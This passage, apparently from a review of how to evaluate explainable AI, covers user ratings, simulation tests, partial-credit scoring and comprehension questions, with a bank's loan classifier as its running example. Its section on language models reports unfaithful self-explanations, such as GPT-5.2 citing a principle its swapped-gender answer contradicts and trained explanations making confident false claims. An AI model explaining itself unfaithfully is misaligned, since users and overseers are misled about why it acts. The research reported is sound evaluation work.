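| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, participants chose the AI's predicted risk for an applicant from five ranges, and in the other two they chose which of three applicants would get the highest or lowest risk. Participants got an average of 2.85 right with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with about 1.9 for guessing.

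Taking the test did not lower people's ratings. The online group's average fell only after they saw their scores, by about a point. In the moderated study, writing an explanation also lowered ratings significantly. Those participants spent about 11 minutes writing, compared with 7 minutes online, so perhaps writing lowers ratings only if people put real effort into it. A researcher who gives people a questionnaire after a test therefore can't assume the test has made their ratings more realistic, at least if they haven't seen their scores.

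The lower ratings aren't necessarily accurate. Someone who knew the relative importance of the seven facts, and so deserved a 4, could still have picked the wrong range for many applicants. Seeing a score of three out of eight might then have led that person to rate their understanding too low. The size of the final drop also depended on how many questions people had got right, as we would expect if they were partly repeating a score they had just seen.

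*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon can also expose the illusion of explanatory depth. This suggests that trying to explain something makes people more modest about their understanding in general. If every clerk lowered her rating by one point after writing an explanation, the average might be more realistic, but the bank would be no better at telling which clerks understood the classifier.

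### Explanations that hide a defect

An explanation may also mislead users about what a system can do. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Illusion of Competence* with AI systems that answer questions about pictures and explain each answer. In half of the cases, the researchers gave the systems the picture in greyscale. Participants always saw it in colour and did not know about the change. The researchers used only questions that the systems answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in greyscale, so that the missing colour was the likely cause of the mistakes.

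Eighty people saw only the system's answers, and another 80 also saw its reasons. For each picture, both groups rated from 1 to 5 whether the system could recognise colours, shapes and materials, whether it understood the scene, and how competent it was. Unlike a satisfaction rating, a rating of colour recognition can be wrong. In the greyscale cases, the correct answer was that the system could not recognise colours.

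In those cases, the average rating of colour recognition was between 1.69 and 1.84 without reasons and between 1.93 and 2.36 with them, depending on the system and the set of pictures. All the other ratings rose as well. The likely cause is that the systems often mentioned plausible colours that they had guessed from the context. One system, given a greyscale photograph, cited green trees and dry grass as its reason for answering that it was autumn. A person who sees green trees in the picture and reads about them in the explanation will reasonably conclude that the system can detect green.

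The effect was modest, and all the average ratings stayed below the middle of the scale, presumably because people could see that the answers were wrong. Some of the increase may have been justified, since the systems could still recognise shapes. For computer-generated pictures of simple objects, the reasons widened the gap between shape and colour ratings from 0.4–0.5 points to 0.6–1.0, which is a change in the right direction, but for photographs the gap narrowed slightly.

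Participants also saw a mixture of systems, with and without colour, so they had little chance to learn how any one of them behaved. The experiment therefore mainly shows what people infer from individual explanations. Someone who used the same classifier every day might eventually notice that its explanations didn't fit its mistakes.

### When satisfaction and tests favour different explanations

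The experiments described so far used explanations with obvious faults, but designers often have to choose between several reasonable ones. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, compared two common types using a simulated app that predicted whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. Causal explanations gave a reason for the result, such as that John was over the limit because he drank five units. Counterfactual explanations described what would have changed the result, such as drinking three units instead of five. A control group read only that John was over the limit.

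The 127 participants made 40 predictions with feedback and explanations, then 40 without either. They also completed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and a similar scale for trust.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanations | 63.6% | 27.83 | 26.15 |
| Causal explanations | 61.4% | 22.79 | 20.21 |
| Description only | 59.0% | 25.86 | 23.12 |

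People were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual than with causal explanations, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, but the two groups did not differ significantly in prediction accuracy. The counterfactual group predicted significantly more accurately than the control group but was not significantly more satisfied.

People who read only a description, with no explanation, gave it an average score of almost 26 out of 40, above the neutral point of 24. The causal explanations may have scored lower because they pointed to a single fact that people could already see, without showing how much it mattered.

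Warren and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with similar results. In one, which used a simulated app for people with diabetes, explanations in the form of contrasting rules made people feel they understood the system's decisions better but did not help them predict its advice. In the other, more complex rules slowed people down and made the task feel harder but had little effect on their accuracy. Users' ratings of an explanation can therefore be too low as well as too high.

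### When they agree

Some studies find that people learn most from the explanation they like best. In *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?*, Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025) showed 293 people pictures of a weather app and a sleep-tracking app. Some saw a short text about how the app reached its forecast or advice, some saw a graph with similar information, and some saw neither. Participants rated how well they understood each app and, if they had seen an explanation, how satisfied they were with it. They then chose which of four statements best described how the app worked.

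The text did better than the graph on all three measures, so a designer would have chosen it by looking at either satisfaction or test scores alone. Test scores were higher by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, perceived understanding by 0.35 and satisfaction by 0.84, both on seven-point scales.

But people's individual ratings were almost unrelated to their test scores. Test scores correlated at 0.13 with perceived understanding and 0.08 with satisfaction, while the two ratings correlated at 0.48 with each other. These results are compatible because averaging over more than a hundred people removes much of the noise in individual answers. An easy-to-read explanation may also raise both satisfaction and understanding, even if the most satisfied readers aren't the ones who learned most.

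The objection that the test was too noisy is very strong here. The test had only two questions with four options each, so someone who guessed had a 44% chance of getting at least one right. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.33, about what two unrelated questions would give (0.32). The ratings of understanding also averaged 6.05 out of 7, so people who understood more had little room to give higher ratings. We therefore can't tell from the correlation of 0.13 how closely perceived understanding would match scores on a good test.

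Ratings also did not reflect the benefit of having an explanation. People who read the text explanation scored 0.24 higher on the test than people who saw no explanation, but they did not rate their understanding of the apps significantly higher. Those without an explanation had presumably relied on their own ideas of how such apps work.

Satisfaction is worth measuring even if it has no connection with understanding because, as Hein and colleagues note, people's experience of a technology may influence whether they use it at all. If the bank's clerks find the explanations tedious, they may stop reading them and so learn nothing from them. The bank could also measure satisfaction alongside a test of understanding, since clerks who are very satisfied but score badly may be the least likely to look for their own mistakes.

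### Getting more information from ratings

Psychologists have studied a similar problem for decades by asking people how well they understood a text and then testing them on it. Usually each person reads several texts, and the researchers check whether people do better on the texts they rated higher. A common measure is the gamma correlation, which uses only pairs of texts that differ in both rating and test result. It equals the share of these pairs that the person ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order.

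*Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval on metacomprehension* reports that the correlation between how well people think they understood a text and how well they do on a test of it averages about 0.25 to 0.27 across studies. At that level, people correctly rank about 63% of pairs of texts by how well they understood them, compared with 50% for guessing, so they have some idea of which texts they understood, but not a very good one.

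People can judge their understanding much more accurately under the right conditions. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* describes experiments in which people waited a while after reading, wrote down keywords for each text, and then judged how well they had understood it. The correlation rose to about 0.70 in adults, which corresponds to ranking 85% of pairs correctly, and to about 0.40 in sixth-graders. This is probably because people had to recall what they had learned, whereas a text still feels familiar immediately after they read it. The review *Metacomprehension* argues that the most common research method may itself keep people's accuracy low, and that they can be highly accurate with a different one.

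These correlations compare different texts for the same reader, while the XAI experiments compared different people. Some people rate everything highly, which weakens correlations between people but doesn't affect how one person ranks several texts. The bank could use the same method by asking each clerk to rate how well she understands the classifier's decisions about salaried applicants, self-employed applicants and recent graduates, then testing her on each group. Her ratings might show where she needs more training even if they were useless for comparing her with her colleagues. The results for texts may not carry over to AI systems, but this would be easy to check.

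The wording of the question probably matters too. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, and that "How does this work?" can refer to either. A clerk who agrees that she understands how the classifier works may mean that she knows which button to press. She would be less likely to misread a question asking whether she could predict the classifier's decision on a self-employed applicant with two missed payments.

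A day after the clerks have used the new screen, the bank could ask them to write down what they think drives the classifier's decisions and then rate their understanding of each type of case. It should also test some of the clerks, without showing them their scores before they give their ratings. If the ratings match the test results reasonably well, the bank could use ratings alone for the remaining clerks. It would have to repeat the check whenever the explanations changed, because clerks might feel almost as confident with less accurate explanations.

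## Tests that ask users to predict what the AI will do

Several of the experiments that compared satisfaction with understanding used prediction tests to measure understanding. These tests also have to meet the requirements for a valid measure. A clerk who knows how the classifier works should be able to predict its decisions, but a clerk who knows nothing about it can sometimes predict them too.

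### Forward simulation

In forward simulation, users predict the AI's output for a new input. To test its new explanation screen this way, the bank would first let the clerks practise on old applications, predicting "approve" or "decline" and then seeing the classifier's decision. Half of the clerks, chosen at random, would also see the explanations. All of them would then predict the classifier's decisions on new applications, without explanations or feedback, and the bank would count the correct predictions.

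Each part of this procedure rules out an easier way to do well. The test needs new applications because clerks might remember the decisions on the practice ones. It can't include feedback because clerks would keep learning from it. It also has to leave out explanations, because many of them reveal the output. For example, LIME, a widely used method, approximates a model's behaviour around one case with a simple weighted sum, and its explanations can include the predicted probability. A clerk who sees a 95% predicted chance of repayment can predict "approve" without a mental model of the classifier.

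The bank should compare the clerks' scores with what they could get without understanding the classifier. With two possible outputs, a clerk who tosses a coin gets 50% on average, but if the classifier approves 70% of the test applications, a clerk who always says "approve" gets 70%. Clerks can also score well by luck. If they have a 50% chance of guessing each answer correctly, about 6% of those who guess will get 14 or more right out of 20.

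The clerks without explanations are another comparison group, showing how much people can work out from practice and common sense. In Warren and colleagues' drink-driving experiment, for example, counterfactual explanations raised accuracy by only 4.6 percentage points over a plain description of each result.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked 32 students to predict whether a neural network would classify a film review as positive or negative, or whether it would put a person's income above $50,000. The study had no separate comparison group. The students first studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for up to 32 new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again.

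Hase and Bansal credit any improvement to the explanations, but the students had also studied the examples twice and taken the test twice, which might have helped them anyway. A group that went through all four stages without explanations would have shown whether it did.

The students started with an accuracy of about 70%, and none of the five kinds of explanation changed it significantly. The estimated effects ranged from −2.6 to +5.7 percentage points, with margins of error of about 9 to 12 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

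### Counterfactual simulation

In counterfactual simulation, users see an input and the AI's output, and predict what the output would be if the input were different. For example, the clerk might read an application that the classifier declined because of two missed payments, and predict whether the classifier would still decline it if the applicant had missed only one, which is close to what a declined applicant wants to know.

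The explanation of the original decision can stay on the screen, since it doesn't directly reveal the new output. Clerks so have less to remember than in forward simulation, where some of Hase and Bansal's students found it hard to retain what they had learned. But the test covers less, because a clerk can learn from an explanation what would happen to one applicant after a small change without knowing how the classifier treats most other people.

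Hase and Bansal also ran this test. The network's output stayed the same for half of the changed inputs, so always answering "no change" would score 50%. The students' accuracy started at about 63% and rose by 9.5 points (margin of error 8.6) when the explanations compared the input with a typical example from the network's training. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 points across both tests combined.

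These were the only significant results among 20 partly overlapping comparisons. At the usual threshold, about one comparison in 20 looks significant by chance, so both results need replication. The students also rated how well each explanation showed them the reasons for the network's output, but the study found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions.

The results of these tests depend on how researchers change the inputs. Hase and Bansal's program turned "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" into "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". The network's output changed from positive to negative, and only 7 of 13 predictions made with explanations were correct. One explanation had given the word "bittersweet" as the condition for a positive output, so users couldn't tell from it what the network would do without that word.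 The new sentence is also unrealistic, since no critic would write it. Hase and Bansal defend such inputs because the network still produces an output for them, and they wanted to assess all of its behaviour. The bank cares more about realistic applications, so it could change an application to resemble another one in its files.

### Partial credit for near misses

Counting correct predictions works well for a classifier that can only approve or decline. But if a system has many possible outputs, nearly everyone may predict the wrong one, and the count can't separate people with a rough idea of the system from people with none.

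Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, ran into this problem with a game like noughts and crosses, played on 36 squares, where four in a row wins. Their 86 participants watched an AI agent play three games and then predicted four of its moves in another game. Only 10 people predicted the first move exactly, 3 the second and 3 the third. About nine in ten predicted the fourth, because it won the game.

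Their solution uses the value that the AI itself assigns to each option. In this game, the value of a square is the agent's estimated chance of winning if it plays there, minus its estimated chance of losing. They define two main measures:

- **Loss in Value** is the value of the option the AI chose minus the value of the option the user predicted.
- **Loss in Rank** is the number of places between those two options when the AI's options are in order of value.

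Suppose the bank has another system, which chooses a customer's credit limit by estimating the profit from each option. For one customer, it estimates no profit from refusing credit, £35 from a limit of £1,000, £62 from £2,000 and £60 from £3,000, so it offers £2,000.

| Clerk's prediction | Right or wrong | Loss in Rank | Loss in Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | right | 0 | £0 |
| £3,000 | wrong | 1 | £2 |
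| £1,000 | wrong | 2 | £27 |
| No credit | wrong | 3 | £62 |

Right-or-wrong scoring treats the clerk who predicts £3,000 the same as the clerk who predicts a refusal, although only the first has nearly understood the system's choice. Partial credit also has a chance level, which is an average Loss in Value of about £23 for someone who picks one of the four options at random.

Loss in Value keeps more information than Loss in Rank. In the experiment, predicting the agent's second-best square gave a Loss in Rank of 1 on both the first and second moves. The Loss in Value was 0.011 on the first move and 0.043 on the second, because the values of the agent's top two squares were closer on the first. But a few decisions with large differences in value can dominate a user's average Loss in Value. Loss in Rank avoids this and works even when the values have no obvious meaning.

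Koujalgi and colleagues also convert ranks into grades, with an A for any of the agent's top four squares. On the second move, 62% of participants chose the same wrong square and got an A. Another measure compares the agent's ranking with a ranking of the options by how many people in a group predicted each one. The score depends on how much the two lists overlap at each depth, with more weight on the top. A group scores 1 if everyone predicts the agent's choice. In one group, most people predicted the best square and the others all predicted the third-best, which gave a score of 0.955. This measure describes groups, so the bank couldn't use it to assess a clerk unless she ranked several options herself.

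The new measures revealed little in this experiment. Participants saw different combinations of three explanations, and right-or-wrong scoring showed no significant differences between the eight groups. Loss in Rank showed one, on the first move (p = 0.042). People who saw one pair of explanations had an average loss of 15.4 places, compared with 5.1 to 10.6 in the other groups. A single significant result could easily be due to chance. In older data from 124 people who predicted which of four areas an agent would attack, neither measure showed a significant difference. The explanations may have made no difference, though, and as Koujalgi and colleagues point out, a measure isn't invalid just because one dataset yields no significant results.

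Hamid, Dodge and colleagues learned more from the method in *Loss in Value*. Their 69 participants predicted 17 moves in the same type of game, with either the original explanations or a revised version. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a difference between the versions on only one move, while scoring by Loss in Value showed differences on six. The researchers identified these differences by looking at plots, so some may be noise, but participants' comments helped to explain them.

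The revised version listed the agent's top five options for its previous move. On three of the six moves, the game was still going the same way, and an option from the list was usually a good prediction. On the other three, the game had changed direction, and people who had seen the list chose an outdated option from it significantly more often than people who hadn't. An average over all 17 moves could have hidden both effects. The result shows that people can predict well by copying from an explanation, and researchers may only notice this when the situation changes.

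With partial credit, someone who plays the game well will have a low Loss in Value even if she knows nothing about the agent, because a competent agent gives high values to sensible moves. Neither study tests for this weakness. The fourth move in Koujalgi and colleagues' experiment is an extreme case, since anyone who knew the rules could see that it won.

### Predicting the right answer instead of the AI's answer

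People seem to predict an AI's behaviour by asking what they would do themselves. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, showed participants 89 pictures and asked which of two labels, one of them correct, an image classifier had chosen for each. Without explanations, participants predicted the correct label on 73% of trials, although the classifier had chosen it for only 30 of the 89 pictures.

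Yang and colleagues call this belief projection. In their theory, people start by assuming that the AI sees what they see. If they get a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI, they compare it with the areas they would have marked as evidence for each label. The researchers had other participants mark those areas and used the drawings to predict how people would respond to each heatmap. Across the pictures, these predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's actual responses.

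Projection is reasonable when an AI is usually right. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, a user who expects it to be right knows something true about it. But projection can produce a high score on a prediction test even when the user knows nothing about how this AI differs from a competent person. The bank's clerks could do particularly well because they know a lot about lending.

Suppose the classifier makes the right decision on 90 of 100 ordinary loan applications. User E has never seen the classifier, so she decides each case herself and predicts that it will agree. She is right about 90% of the applicants, both where the classifier is right and where it is wrong. User F is a poorer judge of loans but has studied the classifier and correctly predicts 80% of its decisions, including 80% of its mistakes.

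User E's predictions match 81 of the classifier's 90 right decisions. They also match one of its 10 mistakes, because she makes the same mistake. If the bank replaces the ordinary applications with 50 that the classifier gets right and 50 that it gets wrong, her predictions match 45 of the right decisions and 5 of the mistakes.

| User | Correct predictions, ordinary cases | Correct predictions, half of them AI mistakes |
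|---|---|---|
| E, who knows lending | 82 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| F, who knows the classifier | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

On ordinary cases User E looks slightly better than User F, but on the balanced test she scores 50%, no better than chance. She would score 50% however good she was at judging loans, as long as she was equally good on both halves, because any improvement in her judgment would gain her matches on one half and lose her as many on the other. A user who knew the right decisions and expected the classifier to be wrong every time would also score 50%.

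Hase and Bansal balanced their tests this way, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs of each kind. For the bank, that would mean equal numbers of correct approvals, incorrect approvals, correct refusals and incorrect refusals. This also stops people from doing well by always predicting the more common output.

The choice of test cases can change which explanations appear to work. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, heatmaps raised the accuracy of people's predictions by about 14 points on pictures that the classifier got wrong and lowered it by about 3 points on those it got right. Two-thirds of the pictures were mistakes, so overall accuracy rose by about 8 points. If only a tenth had been mistakes, the same effects would have lowered overall accuracy by about one point. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong outputs, so that readers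 can estimate the overall effect for any mix of the two.

These participants saw a heatmap for the picture they were judging, so the experiment tested how they read explanations rather than what they had learned about the classifier. For 33 of the 89 pictures, people's predictions were less accurate with a heatmap than without one. The theory suggests this may happen when an AI chooses the correct label because of something in the background. People who would have pointed to the object itself may then conclude that the AI chose the other label.

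Balancing the test doesn't remove every advantage of knowing the task. The classifier's mistakes may involve applications that are hard for anyone to judge. If User E were right about only 60% of those applications, she would make the same mistake as the classifier on the other 40%. She would then score 65 out of 100 on the balanced test without knowing anything about the classifier. The bank could check for this by giving the same test to experienced lenders who have never used the classifier, or by asking clerks for their own decisions on the test applications in a separate session. Only a clerk's predictions in cases where she disagrees with the classifier can show that she knows what it does differently.

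Even a high score on those cases doesn't show that a clerk could explain the classifier. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, many participants who predicted the AI's decisions accurately could not state its rule.

### Prediction and team performance

Some researchers use prediction tests to find out whether an explanation will help people make better decisions with an AI. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this approach in two online experiments about the fat content of meals. In one, people predicted the AI's decisions from its explanations, and in the other, they made the decisions themselves with the AI's help. The results of the prediction test did not indicate how well people and the AI would perform together, and neither did people's ratings of trust and preference.

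This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a prediction test as an easier substitute for measuring decisions. If the bank wants to know whether its new screen leads to better loans, it should evaluate the loans directly.

Scores on prediction tests may not show how well people perform with an AI system. This objection is weaker when the tests are used to measure understanding, because understanding a system and performing well with it are different goals. A clerk may know exactly which self-employed applicants a loan classifier will decline, but not which of them would have repaid. She can predict its mistakes but can't correct them, because she doesn't recognise them as mistakes. Another clerk may accept every decision the classifier makes. If it is right 90% of the time and she is right 70% of the time on her own, her results will improve a lot even though she learns nothing about the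 classifier.

Buçinca and colleagues also let people see the explanation for the decision they were predicting, which Hase and Bansal warn can make the test trivial. Forward simulation on new cases, with the explanations hidden, might have agreed better with team performance, but Buçinca and colleagues' experiments can't show whether it would have. It is still reasonable to expect some connection between prediction and team performance, since clerks who know where the classifier fails are more likely to overrule it at the right moments. But they also need to know enough about lending, and to act on what they know.

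### Predicting language models from their explanations

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, so an obvious test is counterfactual simulation, in which users read an explanation and predict how the model will answer related questions. If a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is that all birds can fly, users would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled users about how the model answers.

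Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) introduced this test for free-text explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old, answered yes-or-no questions and explained their answers. Language models then wrote follow-up questions. Human annotators predicted the answer to a follow-up question only if the explanation logically implied one, using common sense to fill gaps. The researchers left out the other questions. In a second task, where the models chose the better of two replies to a post, GPT-4 made the predictions instead of human annotators.

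On the yes-or-no questions, the annotators' predictions matched the models' answers about 80% of the time. The study had no comparison without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped. The models answered 76% of the original questions correctly. If they did about as well on the follow-up questions, someone who ignored the explanations and always predicted the correct answer would have matched the models' answers nearly as often as the annotators did.

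Chen and colleagues also had people rate how plausible each explanation was, based on whether it was factually correct and coherent. These ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well the explanation predicted the model's other answers. Training a model to give explanations that people approve of may therefore not make it more predictable.

Later studies added a comparison with predictions made without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual setup. A predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and a new question, then predicts the model's answer to the new question, once without the explanation and once with it. The effect of the explanation is the difference in accuracy.

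Hong and Roth (2026) ran this test with both people and language models as predictors in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* The 28 human participants predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. With 700 questions in each condition, the gain is 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be due to chance.

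Language models gained much more from explanations, about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. Part of this gain may come from the models answering more often, since they could decline to infer anything. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so it was a poor substitute for human participants.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the type of follow-up question. Without explanations, people were right 82% of the time when the new question changed a word such as "all" to "some", but 36% of the time when it overturned an assumption behind the original. Some participants' comments showed how explanations could mislead them. One participant read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an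 example of an explanation that is persuasive but doesn't determine the model's next answer.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), five language models, rather than people, made the predictions. They predicted how 18 models, including some of the predictors, would answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will resign. The researchers took both the original and the changed cases from real datasets, and in most tasks the two cases differed in at most two facts. Using real cases avoids the strange inputs that automatic editing can produce.

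They report the gain from explanations as a share of the largest possible gain:

Normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, the normalized gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, with normalized gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points. But all five predictors got the new case wrong for roughly 6% to 15% of the explanations from the models the researchers examined for this. In one example, a traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether four men or four women would die. It let the car continue into the men and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

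Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, which preserved about nine-tenths of the gain. The small remaining advantage suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that another model's explanations lack. But most of the improvement came from having any good reason for the answer. Predictors can use such a reason whether or not it describes how the original model reached its answer, much as User E can use her knowledge of lending.

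Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, also used AI predictors, but on less tidy behaviour. They searched a large collection of mostly real conversations for surprising responses and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, the model Gemma 3 misdescribed a function's range in 26 of 30 responses when two of the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The predictors read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour.

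Some predictors could also use tools that describe the internal activity of the model under study. The predictors were models from three companies, and none of the three tools helped any of them predict better. The tools' descriptions often included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever identified one as the cause of the other. A clerk might have the same trouble with a screen that lists missed payments and a refusal without showing whether the payments caused it.

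Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues found a more consistent benefit, perhaps because they used simpler cases and, as they acknowledge, predictors that weren't the strongest available. A weak predictor can learn from an explanation that adds nothing to what a strong one already knows. Researchers therefore can't assume that an explanation that helps a language model will also help a person, who may know more about the subject or read less carefully.

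These tests are harder to run when the model writes a long answer, because nobody can predict the exact words. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) break each explanation into separate expectations and give partial credit for the share that a new output meets. If a model's explanation is that its news summaries include the key event and important quotations, a summary of another article with only the event scores 50%. GPT-4 Turbo's summaries met 81% to 89% of these expectations, depending on when it gave the explanation, but its medical suggestions met only 51% to 59%. The human annotators checked the new output against the explanation without having to predict anything, so the scores measure how consistently the model followed its explanations, not what a reader would have expected it to write.

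## Comprehension questions, elicited explanations and models of users' beliefs

A clerk who predicts the classifier's decisions well may still misread its explanations, or be unable to tell an applicant why they were declined. Researchers have developed other tests for these abilities. Most take more work to prepare than a prediction test, and someone with a poor mental model can score well on any of them.

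### Questions about what an explanation leaves out

Comprehension questions test whether people have understood an explanation. For example, a clerk looking at a bar chart of factors might be asked which factor counted most against the applicant. These questions are easy to mark because the answer is on the screen. But people can also read things into an explanation, and ordinary comprehension questions won't detect this.

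*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested for both. Its 200 participants saw explanations of models that predicted a person's risk of disease from measurements such as glucose level and body mass index (BMI). For each explanation, they judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled only one of them.

One explanation, for instance, was a bar chart of how heavily the model relied on each measurement. A reader could tell from the chart whether glucose was the most important factor, but not whether a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk, because the bars did not show whether each factor raised or lowered it.

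| Explanation | Correct about what it says | Correct about what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Map of how one person's prediction changes with two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of each measurement's importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Smallest change that would alter the prediction | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself, as an equation or decision tree | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures come from the study's regression coefficients. Guessing among the three answers would get 33% right, so for three of the four explanations people did worse than chance at identifying what was missing.

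They were also nearly as confident about these answers. Average confidence was 72% for statements that the explanation settled and 67% for those it didn't, while average accuracy was 64% and about 28%. Confidence therefore exceeded accuracy by 8 points for the settled statements and by almost 40 for the others. A researcher who asked only about what the explanations said would have found people fairly well calibrated.

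Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easy to understand are also more likely to mislead, but their evidence better supports a simpler conclusion, that people can understand the content of an explanation without noticing what it leaves out. Participants rated the map and bar chart as the easiest to understand, but they were not significantly better at identifying what was missing from the equation and decision tree, which they found hard. Only the explanation that described the smallest change stood out. The study also had just one pair of statements for each type of explanation, so the differences may partly reflect how tricky each statement was.

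Some participants may also have answered from general knowledge, since many people know that a high BMI goes with a higher risk of diabetes. Others may have chosen "cannot infer" when they meant "I don't know". This second problem was probably small, because the least confident participants chose that answer only slightly more often than average.

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) applies the same idea in a setting very close to the bank's. A neural network scored applicants for a higher credit-card limit, and each of 316 participants saw one of two types of explanation. One was a bar chart of how much each factor had raised or lowered an applicant's score. The other was a set of curves showing how the score would change if only one factor varied.

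Participants then answered ten questions about two new applicants. The explanation contained the answers to four, and the right response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation". One of the six was whether a factor was the most important for all applicants, which nobody can learn from an explanation of a single case.

People given only the explanation and a short note about it recognised 28.7% of the unanswerable questions with the bar chart and 16.4% with the curves. Someone who ticked "cannot tell" every time would have scored 60% on the whole test, better than either group. Researchers should therefore report scores for answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

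Interviews with nine other people suggest how these mistakes arise. All nine used the curves to work out which factors had mattered most to the applicant's current score. One reasoned that the steepest curve must belong to the most important factor. But a steep curve for debt means only that the score would change a lot if the applicant's debt changed, not that her current debt contributed a lot to her score. Showing people several explanations together did not reliably correct such mistakes, because some people took the second explanation as confirmation of their misreading of the first.

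Another group practised with a chatbot that told them when an explanation could not answer a question, and then showed them a different explanation that could. In the test, which they took without the chatbot, this group recognised 65.7% of the unanswerable questions with the bar chart and 60.6% with the curves. Their accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, by about 13 points, so they had not simply learned to say "cannot tell" more often.

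The main weakness of all these questions is that they test whether users understand the explanation, which may describe the system inaccurately. Xuan, Small and colleagues avoided this problem by using models simple enough to explain exactly, but a bank that uses a neural network can't do that.

### Choosing the best of several models

Researchers can also test whether people can use explanations to compare systems. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 60 people with little knowledge of AI explanations from three image classifiers with accuracies of about 84%, 72% and 57%. The classifiers agreed on every test picture, so only their explanations differed. Participants had to choose which classifier would be most accurate on new pictures.

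Each person saw explanations from one of four methods, all of which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the answer. These were the results before any training, with 15 people per method:

| Method | Correct choices | Self-rated understanding (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 79% | 4.0 |
| SHAP | 47% | 3.9 |
| LIME | 36% | 4.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21% | 3.7 |

People chose correctly almost four times as often with Grad-CAM as with Integrated Gradients, but rated their understanding only 0.3 points higher. The LIME group gave the highest ratings but did little better than the 33% expected from guessing.

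Ratings matched test results more closely when measuring the effect of training. Some participants then discussed the explanations with a chatbot that Zhang and colleagues had built. Their accuracy and self-rated understanding both rose for all four methods, while the scores of people who reread the material on their own hardly changed. With SHAP, for example, accuracy rose from 48% to 80% and self-rated understanding from 3.8 to 5.6. Only five people per method used the chatbot, so the sizes of these gains are very uncertain.

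People can do well on this test without knowing how the explanations work. Zhang and colleagues chose pictures for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations, so participants could succeed by picking the highlighted areas that made most sense to them. If the bank ran a similar test, an experienced lender would prefer a classifier whose explanations listed missed payments to one whose explanations listed the applicant's postcode. She would probably be right, but she would be using her knowledge of lending, and she would choose wrongly if an inaccurate classifier happened to have sensible explanations. The test seems more relevant to the manager who decides which classifier to buy than to the clerks who use it.

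### Asking people to explain the system

In a teach-back task, users explain in their own words how the system works. *Measures for explainable AI* describes a scoring method in which researchers break both the user's explanation and an expert's into concepts, relations between concepts, and propositions, and then calculate how much of the expert's explanation appears in the user's. In the paper's example, a three-sentence account of cruise control contains ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions.

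This share measures how complete an explanation is but doesn't account for false claims the user adds. Suppose the bank's analysts list five important facts about the classifier. One clerk mentions three of them and nothing else, while another mentions the same three along with six false claims. Both explanations are 60% complete, but all of the first clerk's claims are true and only a third of the second's are. The bank needs to measure both completeness and the share of claims that are true, or clerks could improve their scores by writing down everything they can think of.

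Users can also draw a diagram of the system's parts and how they connect, which researchers score in the same way. Diagrams may suit people who find it hard to describe a system in sentences, but they take time.

Another option is to plant errors in a description and ask users to find them. The bank could write six sentences about the classifier and make one false, for instance by claiming that the classifier is equally accurate for salaried and self-employed applicants. This test is quicker to mark than a free explanation. The bank would also have to count the true sentences that clerks wrongly reject, since a clerk who rejects all six will always find the error.

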